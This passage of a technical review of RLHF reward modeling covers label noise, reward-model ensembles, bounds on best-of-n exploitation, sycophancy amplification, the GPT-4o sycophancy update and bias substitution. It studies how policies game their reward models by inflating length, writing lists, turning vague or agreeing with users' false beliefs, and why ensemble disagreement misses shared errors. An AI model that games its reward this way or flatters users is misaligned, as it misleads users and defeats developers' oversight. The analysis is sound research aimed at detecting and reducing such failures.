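In most of these experiments, the injected errors are largely unrelated to any property of the responses, so they test how well reward learning tolerates random noise but not how it is affected by a bias that labelers share.

Several studies make errors depend on the pair, usually on how close the two responses are. The 2026 scaling study does this with Bradley-Terry noise. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) does it in one test, and its methods held up well. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated teachers who err more often when two recorded behaviors are similar. Algorithms designed for uniform noise often had trouble detecting these errors.

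Wu compared two targeted kinds of flip, both at a rate of 30%. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clearest pairs left it largely intact. This is surprising, because mistakes on close pairs should reduce quality only slightly. Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, whereas a labeler who finds a pair hard is still right about half the time. But that difference doesn't explain why flipping the clearest pairs did so little harm, so the result needs repeating. In any case, closeness does not favor one type of response over another.

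Errors that depend on length can be equally neutral. Suppose labelers err more often when two responses differ greatly in length, regardless of which is better. If the longer response is better in half of these pairs, the errors favor short responses as often as long ones, and the reward model gives length no weight.

Labelers who prefer long answers make a different kind of error, because their mistakes occur mainly when the shorter answer is better. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and compare two sets of labels that are both wrong 20% of the time:

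| | Errors when the better answer is longer | Errors when it is shorter | Fitted reward for being better | Fitted reward for being longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 20% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Preference for length | 5% | 35% | 1.78 | 1.16 |

Both reward models rank every training pair correctly, so an accuracy test on similar pairs would not distinguish them. But if the reward for length keeps growing in proportion, an answer with twice the usual length advantage earns 2.33 for length, more than the 1.78 for being better. A policy that learns to write such answers can raise its reward while its answers get worse. None of the experiments above made this comparison by flipping labels toward one type of response.

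Methods that correct labels during training may not help against such a bias. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. It treats labels as reliable when they match the model's predictions and reverses those that strongly conflict with them. In language-model training, its win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

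However, a single label gives only limited evidence of whether it was flipped. If the true reward gap is g and the label is as likely to be flipped as not, even the best possible test misclassifies it with probability 1/(1 + e^g), which is 30% for a gap of 0.85. Luo and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with large reward gaps, their method learns the right direction even if the flips depend on properties of the responses. But the proof requires the first fit to point in the right direction already. If a bias shared by the labelers has made the model favor long answers, the method could treat correct votes for short answers as flips and reverse them.

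*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates the probability of a flip from the content of the responses, so its model could in principle represent a preference for length. According to Luo and colleagues, this approach is reliable only if its model of the flips is correct, which cannot be confirmed from the labels alone.

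## Ensembles of reward models that share errors

In the simulation by Coste and colleagues, five reward models could fit the same random label flips in different ways, so combining their scores removed much of the damage. Human preference labels also contain patterns that every model learns in the same way. When Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on human labels in 2023, the ensembles reduced overoptimization, but several failures remained because every model in the ensemble rewarded them.

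### Twenty-five reward models per task

The reward models were versions of T5, a Google language model that is tiny by current standards. The researchers pretrained it from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

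- summarizing Reddit posts, with human comparisons of summaries as labels
- helpful dialogue, with part of Anthropic's human preference data as labels
- summarizing news factually, with a reward model that estimates whether the article supports the summary

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to their training data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on dialogue and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. A developer would have had little reason to choose one over another based on validation accuracy alone.

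### Equal accuracy, different choices

The models often disagreed when the researchers used them to select responses. Two of the largest models picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time when they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% of the time when they shared one.

One model's favorite summaries also scored lower with the other models. The table shows how much of the gain from best-of-64, as measured by the model that made the selection, remained when another model scored the same summaries:

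| Reward model size | Other model shares the pretraining | Other model has a different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 94% | 80% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% |

At the largest size, these shares are nearly the same for every n from 2 to 64. This is expected if the scores are roughly normal, because the share that remains then equals the correlation between the two models' scores.

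On that assumption, the variance of a 3-billion-parameter model's scores has three parts: about 76% is common to all the models, 13% comes from the pretraining run and 11% comes from the fine-tuning run. Averaging five fine-tunings of one pretrained model shrinks only the fine-tuning part, so the variance that is not common to all the models falls from 24 percentage points to about 15, and even an unlimited number of fine-tunings would leave 13. Averaging five models with different pretrainings shrinks both the pretraining and fine-tuning parts, leaving about 5.

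The common 76% is not all quality. It also contains every error that the models share, and neither kind of ensemble reduces it.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries from the policy every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged further during training, especially when the KL penalty was low and the models came from different pretraining runs.

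### What the ensembles gained

Each ensemble had five members. These are the win rates for best-of-64 on Reddit summaries when the ensemble used the mean score. A win means that the selected summary scored higher than one from the starting policy:

| Reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tunings | Five pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
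| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, ensembling models with different fine-tunings added 2.0 percentage points, and ensembling models with different pretrainings added 4.7. The ratio between these gains is close to what the variance split predicts. Using a larger model also helped. A single 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretrainings, which have 3.85 billion parameters in total.

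The evaluator, a larger T5 model called T5-XXL, was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors, and the win rates may be too high. As a check, the researchers prompted PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen the preference data, to compare responses. Ensembles also did better than single models in its comparisons. On Reddit summaries, ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but on dialogue the two kinds did not differ significantly in best-of-32.

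Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. The next table shows how the T5-XXL score of Reddit summaries changed when the researchers lowered the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01:

| Reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tunings | Five pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
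| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest models, the lower penalty made the summaries worse in all three cases. Optimizing against a single small model then did more harm than good, since the score fell below the −0.97 measured at a penalty of 0.5, which allows far less optimization. With the medium-sized models, only the ensemble of separately pretrained models still benefited from the lower penalty. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with T5-XXL, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same labels as the reward models misses some of it.

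These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, who called conservative ensembles highly effective. Their labels came from a gold model with random flips, so they contained no human bias for all the members to learn. Coste and colleagues also got their best results from rules that penalize disagreement, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean usually did as well or better. Model size may explain part of the difference. On Reddit summaries, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly with the smallest T5 models (73.1% against 72.1%) but not with the largest (89.5% against 90.0%).

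### Failures that no ensemble prevented

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the optimized policies differed from both the starting policy and the training data. They found five, using 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretrainings:

- In dialogue, about 50% of answers became lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
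- Reddit summaries copied more, and their longest match with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers, a sign that they had become vaguer.

The changes appeared both when the policy trained against individual members and when it trained against the ensemble's mean. For lists, three of the five members reached about 50%, and so did the ensemble.

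The preference data show these habits only weakly. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and optimization made these differences large.

Lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses. Raters may have liked lists for some requests and disliked them for others, leaving the overall rates about equal. The reward models could also have learned to reward something that often accompanies lists, such as an orderly structure. Comparing how often lists occur in preferred and rejected responses would not have predicted this failure.

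The news summaries are a different case because the reward models may have judged support correctly, while the reward left out whether the summary was informative. A short, vague summary makes few claims, so the article can easily support it. Ensembles helped little on this task, and those whose members had different pretraining did hardly better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that every model rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less.

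### Why members extrapolate alike

Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about examples near the boundary between good and bad, where the training data are consistent with several answers. Far from the training data, the members can all be wrong in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that optimization moves the policy's outputs that far from the data.

Suppose that up to 100 extra words improve an answer by 1 point and further words add nothing. The training pairs never differ by more than 100 words. Five reward models learn to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points per 100 words:

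| Extra words | True gain | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 1 | 3.60 to 4.40 | 4.00 | 0.28 |

At 400 extra words, the ensemble's mean score is 3 points too high, but all five models score within 0.4 points of it. The training data determined the slope well but contained nothing about where extra words stop helping, so the models extend nearly the same line.

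Using the lowest score does not help, because it is still 3.60. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that this rule works only if at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation also fails, because the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to length. A multiple below about 14 still rewards every extra word, and a higher one penalizes even the first 100 words, which are useful. A penalty on the variance grows faster than length and could stop the policy at the right point. But finding the right coefficient, which is 100 in this example, requires knowing the length at which extra words stop helping.

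### Later work with larger models

Some later ensembles used larger models but varied only the fine-tuning. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues used models as large as Llama 2 7B. The reward models in each ensemble shared one frozen language model and differed in small added matrices, which often have less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. Random starting values alone left the reward models too similar, so the researchers added a term to the training loss that pushes the matrices apart.

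In a summarization test with 350-million-parameter reward models, optimizing the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimization, but penalizing disagreement among the models controlled it. A gold model had relabeled the training data for that test, so it provides little evidence about biases in human labels. The 7-billion-parameter test used human labels, but its evaluator was trained partly on the same dataset.

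*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how much pretraining matters in larger models, though the evidence does not come from ensembles. The study examined ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. Of two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one ranked "Freedom" first and the other ranked "Love" first.

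Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of that gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. An ensemble that mixes model families could therefore offset some inherited biases. But more preference data would make the members more alike, and any bias in the labels would remain.

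*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ensembles whose members are random draws from a training process. It proves that as the ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy optimized against the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy optimized against the process's average reward model. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. A large ensemble therefore removes the problem if the average reward model is correct, but if that model favors lists, adding members only reproduces the preference more precisely.

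The theorem also shows how the two kinds of T5 ensemble differ. As more fine-tunings of one pretrained model are added, the ensemble approaches the average for that model, including its quirks. Adding more pretrainings averages out those quirks too, but leaves whatever all the models learn from the same preference data.

Developers can instead correct a known bias directly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that this can redirect optimization toward another bias. In experiments it cites, two ways of reducing the correlation between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer response.

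### How much a search can exploit

The variance of an ensemble's error does not by itself show how much harm optimization can do, because best-of-n looks for responses with unusually large errors. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound for this. Suppose a developer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Its overstatement is the amount by which that score exceeds its true quality. If v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean, then

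expected overstatement ≤ constant offset + √(2v log K).

The offset is the part of the error that is the same for every response to the prompt. It inflates the scores but does not affect which response scores highest.

The proof takes two steps. Let z be the error of the mean for one response, after subtracting the offset. For any positive number t,

E[max z] ≤ (1/t) log(sum of E[exp(tz)] over the K responses) ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

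The first inequality holds because the largest of K exponentials is at most their sum. The second uses the assumption that E[exp(tz)] is at most exp(t²v/2), which is true of a normal distribution with variance v. Choosing t = √(2 log K / v) minimizes the right-hand side and gives √(2v log K). The K errors don't need to be independent.

With J members whose errors each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, v = 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J. The table shows the bound for K = 64, without the offset. For comparison, the last two columns give the expected results if quality also has variance 1 and quality and errors are independent and normal:

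| Ensemble | v | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.00 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.4 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.82 | 0.79 | 1.98 |
| Five members, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 2.14 |

Five members with independent errors are thus better than any number of members whose errors have a correlation of 0.4. The bound is fairly loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K with normally distributed errors, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

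Correlation limits a panel's accuracy even without a search. According to a formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), if each member is right 84% of the time, a panel of five independent members is right 98.7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4 between members, a panel of five reaches only 91.7%, and a panel of unlimited size reaches only 94.3%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that under uniform correlation, even the best way to combine the answers leaves some error.

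Searching over more responses makes the problem worse because the bound on overstatement rises with the number of responses, K. For an ensemble with unlimited members whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, going from 64 to 4,096 responses raises the bound from 1.82 to 2.58. With five members whose errors are independent, the bound reaches 1.82 only at 4,096 responses.

### When the bound fails

The tail assumption rules out errors that are rare but very large. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a trick that every member overrates by 10 points, and all other errors are zero. The variance is about 0.01, and using it as v in the formula with K = 10,000 gives 0.43. But a search over 10,000 responses finds the trick 63% of the time. If a response with the trick is selected whenever one appears, the expected overstatement is 6.3. For the bound to hold, v would have to be at least 2.2, more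 than 200 times the actual variance.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it makes highly scored responses more common. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the tail assumption holds at every step given what the search has already found. They say the result does not cover policy training in which this condition fails. A trick that appears once in 10,000 responses at the start could appear in half of them later, as lists nearly did.

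In their tests with real models, a panel of four judges from three model families was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. The researchers selected the best of 32 responses from each of two small language models and used another reward model as the quality measure:

| Generator | Overstatement, one judge | Overstatement, four judges | Loss of quality, one judge | Loss of quality, four judges |
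|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The panel cut overstatement by 33% and 46%, but it cut the loss of quality, measured as the gap to the best of the 32 responses, by only 10% and 16%. A less inflated score therefore doesn't prove an equally large improvement in the chosen response. The comparison covers only one panel of four, and the single judge may have been unusually weak. Errors in the quality measure also look like errors that the judges share, so the true effective number may be higher than 1.5.

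### What disagreement can detect

If an ensemble's members disagree about a response, at least some of them must be wrong about it, apart from differences in scale or constant offsets. That makes disagreement a natural warning signal. But for J members with equal error variance σ² and correlation ρ, its expected size is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

measured as the average squared distance from the mean score. For five members with variance 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.4 lowers disagreement from 0.80 to 0.48, while v rises from 0.20 to 0.52. The ensemble looks more reliable just as its mean becomes easier to exploit.

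The error can also grow much larger with no change in disagreement. At a correlation of 0.4, the members' shared error has variance 0.4 and each member's own error has variance 0.6. If the shared variance rises to 4, disagreement stays at 0.48, but the bound for K = 64 rises from 2.08 to 5.85. A shared error shifts all the members' scores by the same amount, so the differences between their scores don't change. Detecting it requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption.

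High disagreement can be misleading too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small scoring layers on one frozen Gemma model with the same data. The variance of the ten scores for a response averaged more than 4 in each of four benchmark categories. Models trained on identical data can therefore still produce different scores, but part of the variance could come from constant shifts in a model's scores, which do not affect how it ranks responses.

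Disagreement among ensemble members is most useful when they make different mistakes, as they did with randomly flipped labels. It is a poor guide to which labels a developer should check. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which ensemble disagreement was only weakly related to reward models' errors. Using disagreement to choose new comparisons for labeling worked no better than choosing them at random. Discarding the responses on which members disagree could even raise the share of responses that they confidently misjudge, because a long list that every member overrates would pass the filter.

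## Rater preference for agreement and the growth of sycophancy

Lists became very common in the output of the policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, even though the preference data hardly favored lists. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimization amplifies such a habit, and they apply the result to a bias that raters may share, a preference for answers that agree with the user.

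Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user has signaled. If a user writes that a soft-boiled egg surely takes twelve minutes, a response that agrees is sycophantic, while one that says six minutes is a correction. Confirming a true belief doesn't count, and neither does a mistake on a question where the user expressed no view. A policy's sycophancy is its average probability of endorsing the user's belief over a set of prompts that signal false beliefs.

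### How the preference enters the reward

For a given prompt, only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one show which group raters prefer. If raters choose the agreeing response with probability P, Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias as

B = average of log(P/(1 − P)) over all such pairs,

weighting each pair by how often the starting policy writes the two responses. With unlimited comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model that can fit the preferences exactly gives each pair a reward gap equal to its log-odds. B is then the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of corrections. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time on every pair, the gap is 0.20. If they choose it 73% of the time, the gap is 1.

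B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because B averages log-odds, which grow without limit as a preference becomes one-sided. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are polished and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09.

Raters' preferences may also be inconsistent, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No Bradley-Terry model can fit such preferences exactly, so B has to be large enough to outweigh the fitting error. If all the actual and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the average error on the relevant pairs is ε, then

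average reward gap ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.2 and an average error of two percentage points, a B above 0.125, which corresponds to a uniform preference of about 53%, guarantees a reward gap in favor of agreement. Below the threshold, the gap can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses with inconsistent preferences for which B is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

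This analysis assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can learn each prompt separately. A real reward model learns from limited comparisons and generalizes across prompts. It could learn to reward agreement from prompts where the user is right and then also reward it where the user is wrong. B would not capture this effect.

### When optimization makes agreement more common

Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimization, which is the reciprocal of the KL price called β earlier. In their notation, the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by w = exp(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Let g be 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correction, and let E be the average over the starting policy's responses. The new share of agreeing responses is E[gw]/E[w], so the change is

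E[gw]/E[w] − E[g] = (E[gw] − E[g]E[w])/E[w] = Cov(g, w)/E[w].

Since w is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with w under the starting policy. The same condition applies to any behavior g, such as writing lists.

Suppose 20% of responses agree with the user and score one point more than the rest, which correct the user. At β = 2, an agreeing response has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 relative to a correction, so the share of agreeing responses rises to 0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) = 65%. The formula gives the same increase of 45 percentage points when the covariance, 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.39 = 1.02, is divided by the average weight, 2.28.

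A one-point gap requires a strong preference among raters, but at β = 10 (a KL coefficient of 0.1), a preference of just 55% also raises the share from 20% to 65%.

The effect also depends on the starting policy, through the factor 0.2 × 0.8. If only 1% of the policy's responses agree with the user, a one-point gap at β = 2 raises that share to 7%. Shapira and colleagues write that a policy confident in its own knowledge effectively escapes amplification. That holds only while optimization is fairly weak, because at β = 10 the same gap raises the share from 1% to 99.6%.

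For small β, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r), and the average reward gap determines its direction. Under stronger optimization, the highest-scoring responses matter most. In the example with polished and crude answers, if every correction scores zero and 20% of responses agree at the start, B is negative and the share of agreement falls slightly for β below about 0.1. But at β = 2 it has risen to 34%, because the crude answers have almost vanished and the polished ones outscore the corrections. The reverse can also happen if a few corrections score exceptionally well.

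For best-of-n, the response's rank takes the place of exp(βr). If U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, the change in the behavior's frequency is

n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹).

If agreeing responses make up 20% of the total and always outscore corrections, best-of-n sampling returns an agreeing response whenever it draws at least one. That happens 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with 16, whether the score gap is a full point or a hundredth of a point. This calculation is exact for best-of-n, apart from ties, while reinforcement learning only approximates the ideal policy that the exp(βr) formula describes.

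### Testing the prediction

To see how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's guess to factual questions. In other prompts, the user objects to the model's answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to correct it. Three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for prompts with an objection.

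Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-n to another model's ordinary responses. As n grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others. The sign of the reward gap thus predicted the direction of change, even though a different model had written the responses used to measure the gap. This model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before. The sign of the gap alone doesn't explain that increase, since the reward models favored corrections on most prompts.

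The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The instruction to agree also makes responses more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may give that tone higher scores. Some prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. In one template, the user guesses correctly, and if prompts from that template count toward the figure, it is too high.

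None of these experiments measured what raters prefer, so they are evidence about how the reward affects the policy, but not about how raters' preferences affect the reward.

### Evidence on raters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the raters' choice on 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

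Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. A response that endorses a user's false belief gains from matching the user and loses from being untrue, so the regression doesn't show which effect is larger. B measures the balance between the two effects.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which the user states one. For each, they used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic responses. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored this response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The sycophantic response's greater detail could account for part of this. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

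Five crowd workers without internet access also compared each sycophantic response with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 draws made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often and increasingly adjusted its feedback to what users said they liked. In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses that the reward model selected were still sycophantic, compared with 25% for an ideal selector that always prefers the truth. The reward model therefore scored a sycophantic response above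 an available truthful one for about half of these misconceptions.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took into account whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user in three datasets of human preferences. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

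| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, it was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery. They also warn that a reward model could learn from the valid claims to reward agreement in general, but they did not train one on these data to test this.

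Raters may favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and that dataset has by far the largest gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so this is only weak evidence that shared mistakes matter.

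Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback from rules or models instead of people. But model judges can also favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus for rubrics that reward values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewards responses that avoid contentious corrections even if the user is factually wrong. For each rubric, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that used it. For 20 values, they compared a rubric that emphasized the value with one that emphasized its opposite. The rate of inappropriate agreement was higher with the emphasized values, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and by 3.0 points after 1,000 (39.9% against 36.9%). They had picked these values because the values seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate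 agreement and others reduced it.

Sycophancy can also come from earlier stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages. Models that had only gone through pretraining shifted toward an answer that someone claimed in the prompt, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason. All later versions gave in to such objections more often, including those that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training. A policy can therefore be sycophantic before it is optimized against a reward, and that optimization can then amplify the sycophancy.

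### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on May 2. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable responses, so they probably increased sycophancy further. Memory also made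 sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI named one signal that can favor agreement and another that opposed it, and the balance between them changed, so this is not a clear case of several reward signals erring in the same direction. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief one point below a correction, and user ratings score it two points above. With weights of 80% and 20%, agreement scores 0.4 points below the correction overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points above. At β = 2, a share of agreeing responses that starts at 20% falls to 10% in the first case and rises to 27% in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights, but they show how a moderate change in weights can turn a decrease in agreement into an increase.

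Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between responses and their usage. Any preference for agreeable answers therefore introduced the same error into both the reward and the evaluation. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own prompts, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most bias.

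### A penalty on agreement

Developers who can't remove the bias from their labels can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract an amount λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the normally trained one, among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the starting policy does. They prove that the right penalty is

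λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(βr) for agreeing responses and corrections. In the example with a one-point gap, m₁ is e² and m₀ is 1, so λ = 1. The penalty cancels the gap exactly, and the share of agreement returns from 65% to 20%. In the example with polished and crude answers, the penalty at β = 2 is 0.35, even though corrections score higher on average.

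The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities within either group, so training can still favor better-written corrections over worse ones. It also doesn't make the policy less sycophantic than it was at the start. The penalty requires a detector that recognizes both a user's false belief and a response that endorses it. A response can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating agreement, and a policy could learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

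Shapira and colleagues have not tested the formula in training. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

### Side effects of correcting one bias

A penalty on agreement also changes anything else that differs between responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user, such as warmth or length. *Reward Bias Substitution* studies this problem for reward adjustments that target a single feature.

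The simplest case has a reward that adds up length, confidence and quality, each with a weight of 1. Across the starting policy's responses, the three features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Optimization then shifts a feature's average by β times the sum of its covariances with everything the reward counts, including itself. Let longer answers be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, and slightly better, with a correlation of 0.3. At β = 1, the averages shift as follows:

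| Reward | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, confidence and quality | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Confidence and quality only | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Removing length from the reward makes answers shorter, as intended, but it also doubles the rise in confidence and reduces the gain in quality. The paper describes this as pressure moving from length to confidence, but in this linear case, confidence would rise by the same extra 0.5 even if the reward gave it no weight. The extra rise comes entirely from the correlation between shorter answers and higher confidence.

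If length and confidence were positively correlated, removing length would also lower confidence. This would still count as bias substitution under the paper's definition if quality didn't improve, because the definition includes any change in another unwanted feature. The term therefore doesn't always mean that one bias has replaced another.

In the training experiment, a penalty on length did make a policy more confident. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Raising the length penalty from zero to its highest level had these effects:

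| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

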